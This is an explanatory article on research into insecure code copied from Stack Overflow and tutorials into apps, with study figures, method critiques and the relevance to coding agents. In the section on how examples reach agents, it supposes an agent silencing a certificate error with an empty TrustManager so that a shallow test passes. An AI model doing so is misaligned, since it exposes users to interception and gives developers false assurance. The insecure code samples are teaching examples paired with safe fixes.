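# What studies of developers copying insecure code from forums teach about coding agents

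## How example code reaches software and makes it insecure

When developers face an unfamiliar task, such as encrypting a file or connecting to a server, they often find a snippet that does something similar, copy it and adapt it. A snippet is a short piece of example code posted in a forum question, a forum answer or a tutorial. Some snippets contain a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use, and developers who copy these snippets usually copy the flaw too.

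For about a decade, researchers have measured how and how often example code makes software insecure. The same question now applies to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on a developer's instructions, because they also work from examples. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work.

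The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of recurring types of software vulnerability. Each type, or CWE class, has a number. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from text that a user typed, so a user who types part of a command can read or change other people's data.

### Stack Overflow

The best-known source of snippets is Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers that opened in 2008. By June 2025 it held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Each page has one question followed by its answers. Users vote answers up or down, and votes set the default order. Up-votes earn the writer reputation points, which unlock privileges on the site. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Readers can edit a post or comment on it, for example to warn that its code is unsafe.

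An accepted answer on Stack Overflow is the one that satisfied the asker. It need not be the best answer for everyone else, as the company notes in *What does it mean when an answer is accepted?*, a help page for its workplace product. *ok now define answered*, a 2008 post on Stack Overflow's blog, conceded that some askers cannot recognise the best answer and relied on votes to move it up the page. At the time, the accepted answer appeared above all the others. Stack Overflow no longer pins it there, according to an FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss how the site and its sister sites work. Votes come from more people than acceptance does, but they don't record the voters' reasons. A voter may like an answer because it is clear or because it solved the same problem, and nothing on the page shows whether any voter looked at its security.

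The founders expected users to correct mistakes by editing answers. Spolsky wrote in Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008) that a security bug could be fixed this way, so that it would not spend years "poisoning future code". This works only if a reader notices the bug and edits the answer. The edit also doesn't help developers who have already copied the answer, because the site has no record of where its code has been used.

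### Why code that works can be insecure

People often shorten code before they post it. *Ask Better Code Questions (and Get Better Answers) With Reprex*, a University of Virginia Library guide for people who ask on such forums, recommends a self-contained example that lets a helper recreate the problem. Helpers also want the example to be minimal because, as the Software Sustainability Institute's *minimal reproducible example paradox* explains, they cannot study thousands of lines, with all their data and add-on packages, before starting on the fault. People who answer have a similar reason to trim their code, since readers want the few lines that matter. A writer can leave out security measures such as input checks and safe key storage without spoiling the demonstration.

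An encryption example may include a fixed key so that it runs without changes. If a developer keeps that line, every installed copy of the program has the same key, and anyone who takes the program apart can read it. Other flaws come from defaults that don't appear in the snippet. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) describes Java encryption snippets of fewer than five lines that specify only the cipher, "AES". Java then defaults to a mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. Patterns in the data therefore remain visible, even though the program encrypts and decrypts without errors.

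A developer who tries out a snippet normally checks that it works on ordinary input. Security depends on how the code handles input chosen by an attacker, which an ordinary test doesn't include. Researchers who assess generated code therefore often run both functional and security tests. The secure-and-correct rate is the share of generated programs that pass both.

### An example: the empty TrustManager

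When an Android app opens an encrypted connection, the server first sends a certificate, a file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority has normally signed it. Android comes with a list of more than 100 trusted authorities and checks that the signature leads back to one of them. Without this check, the connection would still be encrypted, but the app could not verify which server it had connected to.

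Suppose a developer tests an app against a company server and the connection fails with the message "Trust anchor for certification path not found". Google's guide for app developers, Android Developers' *Security with network protocols*, gives three possible causes. Android may not know the authority that issued the certificate, the server may have signed its own certificate, or the server may have failed to send an intermediate certificate that links its own to a known authority. In all three cases the server may well be the right one, so the refusal looks like a nuisance. The developer searches for the error message. As early as 2013 a handbook for Android programmers, CommonsWare's *SSL on Android* (2013), noted that blog posts and Stack Overflow answers recommended switching the check off. The code they offer looks much like this Java fragment, which condenses a demonstration app from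 a security non-profit, OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0054*:

```java
1  TrustManager[] trustAll = { new X509TrustManager() {
2    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] certs, String type) { }
3    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] certs, String type) { }
4    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() { return new X509Certificate[0]; }
5  } };
6  SSLContext tls = SSLContext.getInstance("TLS");
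7  tls.init(null, trustAll, new SecureRandom());
8  connection.setSSLSocketFactory(tls.getSocketFactory());
```

Line 1 creates a TrustManager, which decides whether to accept a certificate. (X.509 is the standard format for certificates.) Line 2 handles certificates that clients present to a server, so it has no effect in an app that only makes outgoing connections. The flaw is in line 3. Java passes the server's certificates to `checkServerTrusted`, which should raise an error if something is wrong with them. The method is empty, so it never raises an error, and Java treats any certificate as trusted. Line 4 is there because the interface requires the method, and it returns an empty list of authorities. Lines 5 and 6 close the definition and prepare a set of rules for encrypted connections. Line 7 replaces Android's own TrustManager with the new one, and line 8 applies the result to the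 app's connection.

The error message disappears and the app receives data. In OWASP's demonstration, the app fetches a page from a site with an expired certificate and reports a normal response.

Suppose a customer uses the app on public Wi-Fi. An attacker on the same network can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack by tampering with the lookup that turns the server's name into an address, so that the app connects to the attacker's machine instead. That machine presents a certificate the attacker made, with the real server's name in it. The certificate therefore passes Android's name check, and line 3 accepts it. The attacker's machine decrypts the traffic, copies the passwords and forwards everything to the real server, so the app seems to work normally. The Software Engineering Institute's secure-coding rules list "trusting all certificates" as a pattern that exposes users' data. Fischer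 and colleagues found a single snippet of this kind in 180,388 Android apps.

The safe repair depends on the cause. If the company runs its own certificate authority, the developer can name it in a configuration file of the kind that Android Developers' *Network security configuration* describes:

```xml
<network-security-config>
  <domain-config>
    <domain includeSubdomains="true">api.shop.example</domain>
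    <trust-anchors>
      <certificates src="@raw/company_ca"/>
    </trust-anchors>
  </domain-config>
</network-security-config>
```

The developer stores the authority's certificate in the app under the name `company_ca` and adds a line to the app's manifest that points to the configuration. For this domain and its subdomains, Android then accepts only certificates that lead back to the company's authority. It applies its usual rules to every other server. For a test server, the developer can put the same `trust-anchors` entry inside a `debug-overrides` element, which Android ignores in the version customers install. If the server fails to send an intermediate certificate, someone has to correct the server, and the app needs no change.

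To fix the error properly, the developer has to find out which cause applies, obtain a certificate file and edit the project's configuration. Pasting in the eight lines of an empty TrustManager is less work and removes the error whatever its cause.

### Four steps at which researchers can measure the problem

In the life cycle that Fischer and colleagues describe, someone posts an insecure snippet, a developer copies it, customers receive it and an attacker exploits it. Researchers can rarely observe the attack, but they can measure four steps that come before it.

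1. Insecure examples exist. Researchers collect snippets and judge each one, by hand or with a program. The result is a share of snippets, and it depends on how strictly the judges define "insecure". It does not show that anyone uses them.
2. Someone finds an insecure example and chooses it. Researchers study this with experiments in which they give developers a programming task, control which sources they may consult and examine the code that comes out.
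3. The example enters a program. Researchers compare published programs with known snippets and look for code clones, pieces of code that match closely enough to suggest copying or a common source. A clone does not settle provenance, which means where the code came from. The developer and the person who posted the snippet may both have copied from a third place.
4. The example stays there. Researchers compare successive versions of a program to see whether anyone removes the flaw. Someone may meanwhile have corrected the original post, but the developers who copied it receive no notice.

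A figure for one step is a poor guide to the next. When a third of the snippets on some subject are insecure, the share of insecure programs could be much lower if developers avoid those snippets, or higher if the most popular snippet is one of them.

### How an example reaches a coding agent

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that generates text or code from its context: the user's request, the conversation so far, and any files or pages it has been given. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a model with tools to read files, edit code, run commands and sometimes search the web. As Sun and colleagues explain, the output of each tool goes into the model's context, and the model uses it to decide what to do next. An agent can therefore work on a task in many steps. It can run the app from the example above, get the same certificate error, make a change and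 run the app again. An empty TrustManager would make the error disappear for the agent just as it does for a person, and a test that checks only for a response from the server would pass.

Developers have moved much of their searching to AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who used these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that new questions on the site fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026. The old answers are still there. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a senior vice-president of the company as saying that critics confuse a change in how people reach the knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. A forum example can reach an agent in three ways.

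One way example code reaches software is through a model's training data. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a very large collection of text and code well. That collection can include forum posts, and Stack Overflow advertises licences to its archive as a way to improve AI. A model that writes an empty TrustManager from its training is like a programmer who picked up a habit from forum posts years ago and no longer remembers which ones. The collection may also have included the warnings under those posts, which may have pulled the model towards safer code. But when the model writes code from its training, it does not see the original posts' votes, dates or comments. Later corrections to a post do not change a model that has already been trained.

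Retrieval, which means finding documents or code relevant to a task and placing them in the model's context, comes closest to a person reading a forum. An agent with web search can look up the error message and open the same answer that a developer would have found. It may equally open Google's documentation, which has the warning and the safe configuration. Unlike a developer reading the page, the agent may not see the votes and comments, because the tool that converts the page to text may drop them. The person who set the task may never see the page at all. However, an agent's log can record every page it opened, so researchers may be able to trace where code came from more easily than with a developer who keeps no notes.

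The last route is code already in the repository, where a software project's files are stored. Agents open existing files to find functions they can reuse and to match the project's style, as programmers new to a team do. Unlike a forum post, project code usually has no votes or public comments, and it can seem more trustworthy because it already runs in the product. The project may also have an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells agents how to work there and may ask them to follow existing conventions. An agent asked to write a new connection can therefore use an empty TrustManager that has been in the project for years as its example, even if the forum answer it came from now includes a correction.

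## Forum and tutorial code found in published software

The results of searching published software for known code examples depend heavily on the rule for deciding when two pieces of code match. Developers rename variables and add lines when they adapt a snippet, so a rule that requires identical text misses many copies. A looser rule also catches similar code that two people wrote independently because there are few ways to do the task. The four searches below use different rules on different kinds of software, and the share of programs in which they found a known flaw ranges from about 0.2% to 15%.

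### Searching 1.3 million Android apps

The 15% comes from Fischer and colleagues. They took all the code from a March 2016 copy of Stack Overflow's Android discussions, which had 818,572 questions and 1,165,350 answers, and kept the snippets that use a Java or Android security library, such as those for encryption, secure connections and certificates. Forum code often leaves out the lines that identify a library, so they used a tool called JavaBaker to infer it from class and method names. The filtering left 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

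Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 answer snippets by hand, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure if, for example, it used an outdated cipher, contained a fixed key or accepted any certificate. They counted code as secure if it broke good practice without allowing an easy attack, or if its safety depended on a value that the developer would fill in. They found 420 insecure snippets.

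The researchers used these labels to train a support vector machine, a classifier that learns to separate two groups of documents. It compared only the words and symbols in each snippet, giving more weight to rare ones, and did not analyze what the code does. It classified 1,161 of the 3,834 snippets as insecure.

The classifier missed insecure snippets more often than it wrongly flagged secure ones. In the best of five test runs, it flagged 72 snippets, 7 of them wrongly, and missed 19 of the 84 that the reviewers had called insecure. Over repeated runs it found about three-quarters of the insecure snippets, so the count of 1,161 is probably too low. However, all the test snippets came from answers, so the error rate on question snippets is unknown. Fischer and colleagues had kept questions out of the training set because they expected them to add noise. The labels also reflect the forum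 in 2016, and such results can become outdated. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Bugiel and Jallow, 2025) repeated six studies on newer data and got significantly different results for four.

The last step was to look for the snippets in apps. Google Play distributes apps as compiled code rather than source code, so Fischer and colleagues converted apps and snippets into a common format. About 85% of the answer snippets and 67% of the question snippets could be converted. Most of the others had too many errors. For each method (a named block of code in Java), the researchers then built a program dependency graph, which records which instructions use the results of which others. Renaming variables or reordering lines that don't depend on each other does not change the graph.

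Comparing millions of graphs directly would take too long, so the researchers split each graph into blocks that share no data. For each block, they counted the instructions of each type and the connections leading out of them. To compare two blocks, they added up the smaller of the two counts for each type and divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose, leaving connections aside, that a snippet's block creates one object, makes four method calls and returns once, while a block in an app does the same with five calls. The similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. The study required at least 0.91, so one extra call prevents a match in a block this small.

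Short snippets have small graphs, which unrelated code can also produce by chance. To count as a match, the method in the app therefore also had to contain every security library call in the snippet and every constant, such as the text "AES" or a fixed key.

The researchers searched 1,305,820 free apps downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016. They found a security-related snippet in 200,672 apps, or 15.4%. Of those, 196,403 had at least one insecure snippet, which is 97.9% of the apps with a security-related snippet and 15.0% of all apps. The apps with insecure snippets included 14,944 business apps and 4,243 finance apps.

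### One snippet behind most of the matches

The 97.9% figure is a share of apps, and an app with one insecure snippet counts as insecure even if it also contains several secure ones. The figure also depends heavily on one snippet, the empty TrustManager, which appeared in 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all apps studied. So of the 196,403 insecure apps, about 152,000, more than three-quarters, count as insecure only because of the empty TrustManager. Without that snippet, the 97.9% would fall to 91% at most.

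The results by subject are just as uneven:

| Subject of the snippet | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 114 | 698 |
| Hash functions | 14 | 4,012 |

For encrypted connections, almost every match was insecure. One likely reason is that apps that keep Android's normal certificate check need no special code, so there is little secure code to copy. For ordinary encryption, secure and insecure matches were nearly equal in number, and one snippet that uses AES in the weak ECB mode appeared in 18,000 of the 21,239 insecure apps. Matches for hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, were nearly all secure.

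The careful matching rule also couldn't be applied to the empty TrustManager, because its methods contain no instructions and so there is no graph to compare. Fischer and colleagues instead checked whether the name of each empty method they found in an app was one of the three that a TrustManager has. They say, plausibly, that this finds empty TrustManagers without false alarms. But Java's interface prescribes those three names, so an empty TrustManager written by a programmer who has never visited Stack Overflow would match too. The figure of 180,388 is therefore good evidence of how many apps contained this dangerous code, but weak evidence of where their developers got it.

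Most matches were to code in questions rather than answers. The study found question snippets in 198,347 apps and answer snippets in 40,786, with many apps in both groups. The researchers had assumed that developers mostly copy from answers, since answers are meant to solve the problem. Developers may copy from questions too, particularly when the code works and the question is about something else. But people who ask questions often paste in code from their own projects, so some of this code may have been copied from an app to the forum.

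### Popular snippets and snippets with warnings

Fischer and colleagues also checked whether the forum's scores and view counts kept developers away from insecure code. They ranked the insecure snippets by the number of apps that contained them and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The snippets found in more apps had many more views and slightly better scores (up-votes minus down-votes). Answers in the top quarter had an average score of 7.21 and 11,915 views, compared with 6.37 and 7,805 in the bottom quarter. Questions in the top quarter had an average score of 1.87 and 2,792 views, compared with 1.27 and 1,373 in the bottom quarter.

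They then looked for comments that warned of a security problem:

| Snippets | Average score, questions | Average score, answers | Average views, questions | Average views, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3.4 | 4.8 | 1,467 | 4,341 |
| Insecure | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2,254 | 8,117 |
| Insecure, with a warning | 2.4 | 15.5 | 4,081 | 16,534 |
| Insecure, without a warning | 2.3 | 6.2 | 2,812 | 10,001 |

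The second row's average for all insecure answers, 4.4, should lie between the last two rows' averages for insecure answers with a warning (15.5) and without one (6.2), but it is lower than both. The second row must therefore cover a different set of snippets, so only the last two rows can safely be compared with each other. In those rows, insecure answers with a warning scored more than twice as high as those without.

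Snippets with warnings also appeared in more apps than snippets without them. The empty TrustManager topped the list even though people had commented on its dangers. A post with many readers is more likely both to have its code copied and to have its flaw spotted, so this pattern doesn't mean that warnings attract developers. The study also did not compare dates, so some developers may have copied the code before anyone wrote the warning. It does show that warnings were not enough to keep heavily read snippets out of apps.

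### The provenance problem

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out that the code in both the forum post and the app came from a third source, such as a tutorial. They think this is unlikely for three reasons: Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind, a laboratory study had found that developers relied on it most often for security-related problems, and snippets with more views turned up in more apps, as one would expect if readers were copying them.

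The first two reasons make copying from the forum plausible in general, but they are weak evidence that a particular snippet was copied. The third has another explanation. If many developers face the same certificate error, the question about it gets many views and many apps contain a workaround, whether or not the developers took it from that page.

Libraries make the count even harder to interpret. Android apps usually include other companies' code, for example to show advertisements, and Fischer and colleagues describe no step that separates it from the app developer's own code. If one popular library contained an empty TrustManager, thousands of apps could include it although only one person had written or copied it. Users of those apps would be just as exposed, but the number of apps would greatly overstate how many developers had copied the code.

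Researchers can do better with open-source software, because its source code and history are public. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, shows the comments in their code and the date each line was added.

### C++ files that link to an answer

Some developers put a link to Stack Overflow next to the code they copied from it. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) used these links to select code examples to study. It started with SOTorrent, a dataset that holds every version of every Stack Overflow post and lists the GitHub files that link to them. The dataset contained about 1.07 million answers to C++ questions, and GitHub files linked to only 1,770 of the answers that contained code.

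The researchers extracted 72,483 C++ snippets from all versions of these answers. Most were exact repeats, since each edit to a post stores its code again, and 2,056 distinct snippets remained. Three graduate students trained in C++ security read them all and marked 498 as possibly vulnerable. After a second, more detailed review, they judged 99 snippets in 69 answers to be vulnerable, about 5% of the distinct snippets. The work took 868 hours.

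The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement before discussion was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A group of 12 students then discussed the cases and voted. The most common label was CWE-1006, "bad coding practices", which covers weaknesses that suggest careless work but are not necessarily vulnerabilities. Stricter reviewers could have counted considerably fewer than 99.

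One of the 99 comes from an accepted answer with a score of 263 and more than 174,000 views. It builds a random string by picking characters from a list:

```cpp
s[i] = alphanum[rand() % sizeof(alphanum)];
```

A C++ string literal ends with an invisible zero character, which `sizeof` counts, so the code occasionally picks the zero and the string ends too early. The function `rand()` is also too predictable for passwords or keys. A developer who runs the code a few times sees strings that look random.

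Verdi and colleagues report in their results section that 2,859 GitHub files link to one of the 69 answers, but their abstract describes the number as GitHub projects in which developers reused the 99 snippets. A file with a link may not contain the flawed code, because the developer may have taken another snippet from the same answer, corrected the flaw or only cited the explanation. The researchers searched the files for sequences of keywords typical of each flaw and found 287 that might contain it. When they inspected these files, they found that developers had corrected the flaw in 34. The other 253, about 9% of the files with a link, still had it.

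The reliability of the keyword search is hard to judge. The researchers tested it on 296 files and report that it was right for 79% of them. They also tested a search with randomly chosen keywords on the same files. The published counts for the two tests contradict each other, because they imply that 252 of the files were vulnerable in the first test and 76 in the second.

A link is much better evidence of where code came from than similarity alone, but counting only linked code leaves out everyone who copies without a link. In an earlier survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, 49% of 122 Stack Overflow users said they did this. The 253 files are therefore a small part of the copying, and the developers who named their source may have been more careful than the rest.

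### Flaws from PHP tutorials

Most tutorials lack the votes and comments that forums have. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) looked at tutorials for PHP, a language for web applications. They searched Google for six phrases, such as "php search form", and read the first five results for each. Of the 30 tutorials, 9 contained a vulnerability. Six had SQL injection, and three had cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers.

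The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could use such tutorials as a guide to flaws in real applications. They turned each flawed passage into a template that keeps its grammatical structure and records which variable feeds which statement, but accepts any variable name and any text. A simplified version of one of the flawed passages looks like this:

```php
$query = "SELECT name FROM users WHERE id = '$_POST[id]'";
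$rows = mysql_query($query);
```

The first line puts text from a visitor into a database command, and the second runs the command. The template matches any two lines that build a string containing an outside value, store it in a variable and pass that variable to a function.

They searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub and found 820 matches. After reading each one, they confirmed 117 vulnerabilities, about four-fifths of them SQL injection. Many of the others were harmless because the value did not come from a visitor. Some matches had a different flaw altogether. A template for SQL injection also found code of this kind:

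```php
$path = "images/{$_GET['id']}.png";
$file = fopen($path, "r");
```

Here a visitor can supply a path that leads out of the image folder, and the program may open a private file. The code has the same structure as the tutorial's, but nobody would copy a database query to open an image. The developers had made the same mistake of trusting a visitor's text.

Only 8 of the 117 vulnerabilities replicated tutorial code, and all 8 came from one tutorial on the first page of Google's results. Unruh and colleagues nevertheless describe a "substantial, if not causal, link" between insecure tutorials and vulnerabilities. The 8 replicas are convincing evidence of copying, but the other 109 vulnerabilities could have come from the tutorials, from other pages that teach the same habit, or from developers who made the mistake on their own.

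Unruh and colleagues divided the projects by their number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them:

| Stars | Projects | Matches | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 42,064 | 269 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 4–9 | 16,037 | 528 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 10 or more | 6,314 | 23 | 2 | 0.3 |

The share of vulnerable projects is about equal in the least popular and middle groups, and only the most popular group differs. The researchers conclude that the share is highest among the least popular projects, but their percentages are shares of matches: 30% of the matches in the least popular group were vulnerable, against 7% and 9% in the other two. During their review, they noticed that more popular projects used newer database functions, which don't have this weakness. The true number of copies may be well above 8, because the rule also misses any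 copy into which a developer has inserted a line, and the search covered only projects under 3 MB.

### Fixes that do not reach the copies

Forum users sometimes correct an insecure answer. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) asked whether the corrections reach projects that already contain the code. They took 1.5 million Java, JavaScript, Python and C snippets edited at least once and compared their 3.5 million versions with the code in 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They used only versions with at least ten lines, because shorter snippets match too much ordinary code. They excluded copies of other projects, abandoned projects and teaching material.

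The comparison found common code in 108,134 places. On average, each place matched code from three different snippets, because people post the same code repeatedly. The researchers used filters to pick the most likely source. If the file linked to a post, they kept only that post. They dropped snippets that appeared on Stack Overflow after the code had entered the project. Among the rest, they preferred the closest match, then answers over questions, then the post with the highest score.

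The date filter gives a rare measure of how often matching code cannot have come from the matching forum posts. Of the 102,236 places that reached this stage, 17,694, or about one in six, matched only snippets that were newer than the project's own code. A study that ignores dates would count all of these as copies. Dates cannot show whether the other matches were copied, because the project and the post may both have used an earlier source. The researchers also tested the remaining filters on 315 places where a link identified the source answer, and the filters picked the right post in 304. Developers who name their source may not be typical, so this figure may overstate the method's accuracy.

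After filtering, 2,824 projects contained code that matched a Stack Overflow snippet. Of these, 2,109 had at least one outdated snippet, meaning that the forum had a newer version. Jallow and colleagues searched the full history of the affected files and found no sign in any project that a developer had later adopted a newer version.

Most of these updates had nothing to do with security. The researchers searched comments and edit notes for words that suggest a security problem or a bug, then read each of the 505 posts that matched. They found 26 posts with real fixes that were missing from a total of 43 projects. In 38 of these projects the flaw belonged to a CWE class, and the other five had ordinary bugs. So about 18% of the popular projects had an outdated snippet, while 0.4% lacked a known fix. The 0.4% is a minimum, because the researchers treated a snippet as secure if nobody on Stack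 Overflow had pointed out a problem.

One of the 43 was Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine. Its code included a Java snippet for formatting XML, a common format for structured data. The snippet let XML documents load other files, so an attacker could use one to read confidential data. This version of the snippet was posted on Stack Overflow in February 2011, and a developer added it to the project in January 2012. Almost ten years after it was posted, a reader pointed out the flaw in a comment. The snippet was fixed on Stack Overflow in March 2021, but the project kept the old version.

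Such delays were common. The researchers could reconstruct the order of events in 29 cases. On average, the first comment about a snippet's flaw appeared almost four years after the snippet was posted. In 17 cases the project already contained the code by then, so the developer could not have seen a warning. In the other 12, the comment had been up for more than a year on average when the developer added the code. Fischer and colleagues' finding about warnings probably mixes these two situations. Links did not help much either, since 13 of the 43 projects named the Stack Overflow post in their code and still missed the fix.

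### What maintainers said about the flaws

None of the four searches attacked a running product, so they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use. That depends on the program around the code. An empty TrustManager is serious in a banking app but matters little in a tool that developers run only on their own test network. Fischer and colleagues checked that the code was in the part of the app that other code can call, but they didn't check what data passed over the connection.

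Two studies reported flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs, with very different results. Verdi and colleagues sent 174 automated reports to GitHub projects and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaw, but only two said they had fixed it, and eight left the code alone because they said it would never be exposed online. Jallow and colleagues sent 51 notices to their 43 projects, by e-mail or security mailing list where the flaw affected security, and 33 projects made a fix. These projects were popular and active, and the researchers had confirmed each flaw by hand and could point to a published correction. For this group at least, the old code had probably survived because nobody had told the maintainers about it.

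Matching code also cannot show what a developer intended. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some developers had turned off the certificate check for testing and forgotten to turn it back on, while others did not understand what the check was for. The finished app contains the same empty method in either case.

A search of finished software also can't show whether the forum made the programs less secure, because it has no comparison group. A developer who found no snippet for a certificate error might have read Google's documentation and configured the app properly, or might have written the empty method unaided. Only an experiment with developers can distinguish between these possibilities.

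## How insecure forum examples are, and whether votes and edits correct them

Some researchers have searched published software to see where insecure snippets end up. Others have studied the forum itself to find out how many of its examples are insecure and whether votes, comments and edits steer readers away from them. Their figures depend heavily on who or what judges the code. A program can check a million snippets but makes more mistakes than people, who can carefully read only a few thousand.

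### Java answers judged by hand

Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, judged answers in the context of the whole page. They collected 22,195 Stack Overflow pages containing the words "java" and "security", kept those with code and an accepted answer, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. That left 497 questions from 2008 to 2016, or 503 in the conference version, Meng and colleagues (2018). For each question, they worked out what the developer was trying to protect, read the other answers and the comments, and decided whether the accepted answer protected it. They found insecure accepted answers in three subjects:

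| Subject | Questions examined | Insecure accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | 11 | 9 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 12 | 5 |
| Password storage | 6 | 3 |

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as a money transfer, to another site where the visitor is logged in. Spring Security, a Java library for web applications, blocks this by default by rejecting requests that lack a special token. Five developers whose programs failed for this reason accepted the advice to turn the protection off, which removes the error, as the empty TrustManager does. One reported that it had worked and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

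Of the 29 accepted answers in the table, 17 were insecure. The table covers only subjects in which the researchers found flaws, so this is not the rate for Java security answers in general. The table lists 11 questions about encrypted connections, but the researchers report 22 elsewhere in the paper.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample and fixed rules. They extracted 25,855 snippets from Java answers that seemed to use a security library. To have few enough to read, they kept the 8,690 that closely matched at least one other snippet on the forum. They called a snippet insecure if it broke any rule on a list, for example by accepting any certificate, using a fixed key or hashing passwords with the outdated function MD5. They called it secure if it used a security library and broke no rule.

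About a third of the snippets (3,121) were related to security. They came from 1,429 answers, 644 of which (45%) contained insecure code. The share was 70% for answers about encrypted connections but only 6% for answers about public-key encryption.

The rules were strict. They require a program that sets up an encrypted connection to specify a recent version of TLS, the protocol for such connections. Line 6 of the TrustManager example, which specifies only "TLS", would make an answer count as insecure even without the empty method. The rules also apply later knowledge to old answers. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used TLS 1.0, whose flaws became known a few years later. The people who posted them may have given good advice at the time, but a developer who copies the code today still gets the flaws. The sample contains only code that people posted more than once, so the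 45% describes the forum's repeated examples, which also had more views than the rest.

### Scores, accepted answers and reputation

In this sample, insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. Chen and colleagues therefore also ranked all the answers by score and tested whether insecure ones tended to rank higher. The p-value was 0.97, which means that if score and security were unrelated, a difference in rank at least this large would turn up 97% of the time. So a few insecure answers had very high scores, but there is no sign that insecure answers in general scored better or worse than secure ones. A high score shows that many people found an answer useful, but it is almost no evidence of whether the code is secure. Someone may even have already pointed out a flaw, since Fischer and colleagues found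 that insecure answers with a warning scored higher than those without.

Acceptance was no better as a guide to security. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, as were 405 (45%) of the 893 others.

Reputation may help a little. Stack Overflow lets "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, edit or delete other people's posts. In the paper's results section, 71 of the 208 answers from trusted users (34%) were insecure. (The introduction gives 26 of 72, a similar share.) By subtraction, 573 of the 1,221 answers from everyone else (47%) were insecure. The researchers conclude that reputation fails as a guide, but these numbers suggest it is a weak one. Part of the gap could come from the subjects that trusted users choose. On encrypted connections, where most answers were insecure, people who posted insecure answers had slightly more points on average than those who posted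 secure ones.

Finding the same code in several answers doesn't show that it is secure either. Groups of matching insecure snippets averaged 3.8 members, compared with 3.0 for secure ones. Some users reuse their own code to answer many questions. One Android expert with 17,700 points had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without knowing about the flaws. An agent that opened several answers and chose the code they agreed on could easily pick an insecure snippet.

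Secure and insecure snippets can also look almost identical. The researchers examined ten groups that contained both, and the snippets in each group differed only in the values passed to the same functions. One user had posted AES encryption in the weak ECB mode for one person and in a safer mode for another, as each had asked. The answers did not mention that ECB is weak.

### Six studies repeated on newer data

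All these counts describe the forum as it was when the researchers downloaded it. Bugiel and Jallow asked how long such results stay true. They looked for studies from 2005 to 2023 that examined the security or faults of Stack Overflow code, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to screen about 10,000 abstracts and then checking the selected papers themselves. Of the 42 studies they found, only four used the edit history of the posts, and only one discussed how later edits might affect its results.

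They then repeated six of the studies on newer copies of the forum:

| Subject | Data | Original result | Result on newer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets with a weakness | 2018, 2022 | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Python questions with an insecure answer | 2018, 2022 | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Precision of DICOS, a detector of insecure posts | 2020, 2022 | 91% | 11% |
| JavaScript snippets that break no coding rule | 2018, 2022 | 0 | 9 |
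| Java security snippets, first set | 2016, 2023 | 2,370 labels | 9 labels changed |
| Java security snippets, second set | 2018, 2023 | 16,343 labels | 8 labels changed |

Bugiel and Jallow report significantly different results for the first four and stable results for the two sets of Java snippets. They had excluded studies whose data or tools they could not obtain. They had also excluded studies with hand-made labels, because other people might label the same code differently. Because of these exclusions, four out of six is not an estimate of the share of all 42 studies whose results would differ. The JavaScript study has little to do with security, since over four-fifths of the violations it found were matters of style, such as missing semicolons.

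The researchers attribute the differences to changes in the forum. But repeating a study can also give a different result because the tools have changed, and the researchers' own figures show that this happened in at least two of the four cases.

### Why the count of flawed C and C++ snippets rose

The C and C++ figure comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow*. They used Cppcheck, a static analyser, which is a program that looks for flaws in code without running it. Such a tool can be right about the code and still wrong about the danger. Take this C function:

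```c
void greet(void) {
  char *name = malloc(32);
  fgets(name, 32, stdin);
  printf("Hello, %s", name);
}
```

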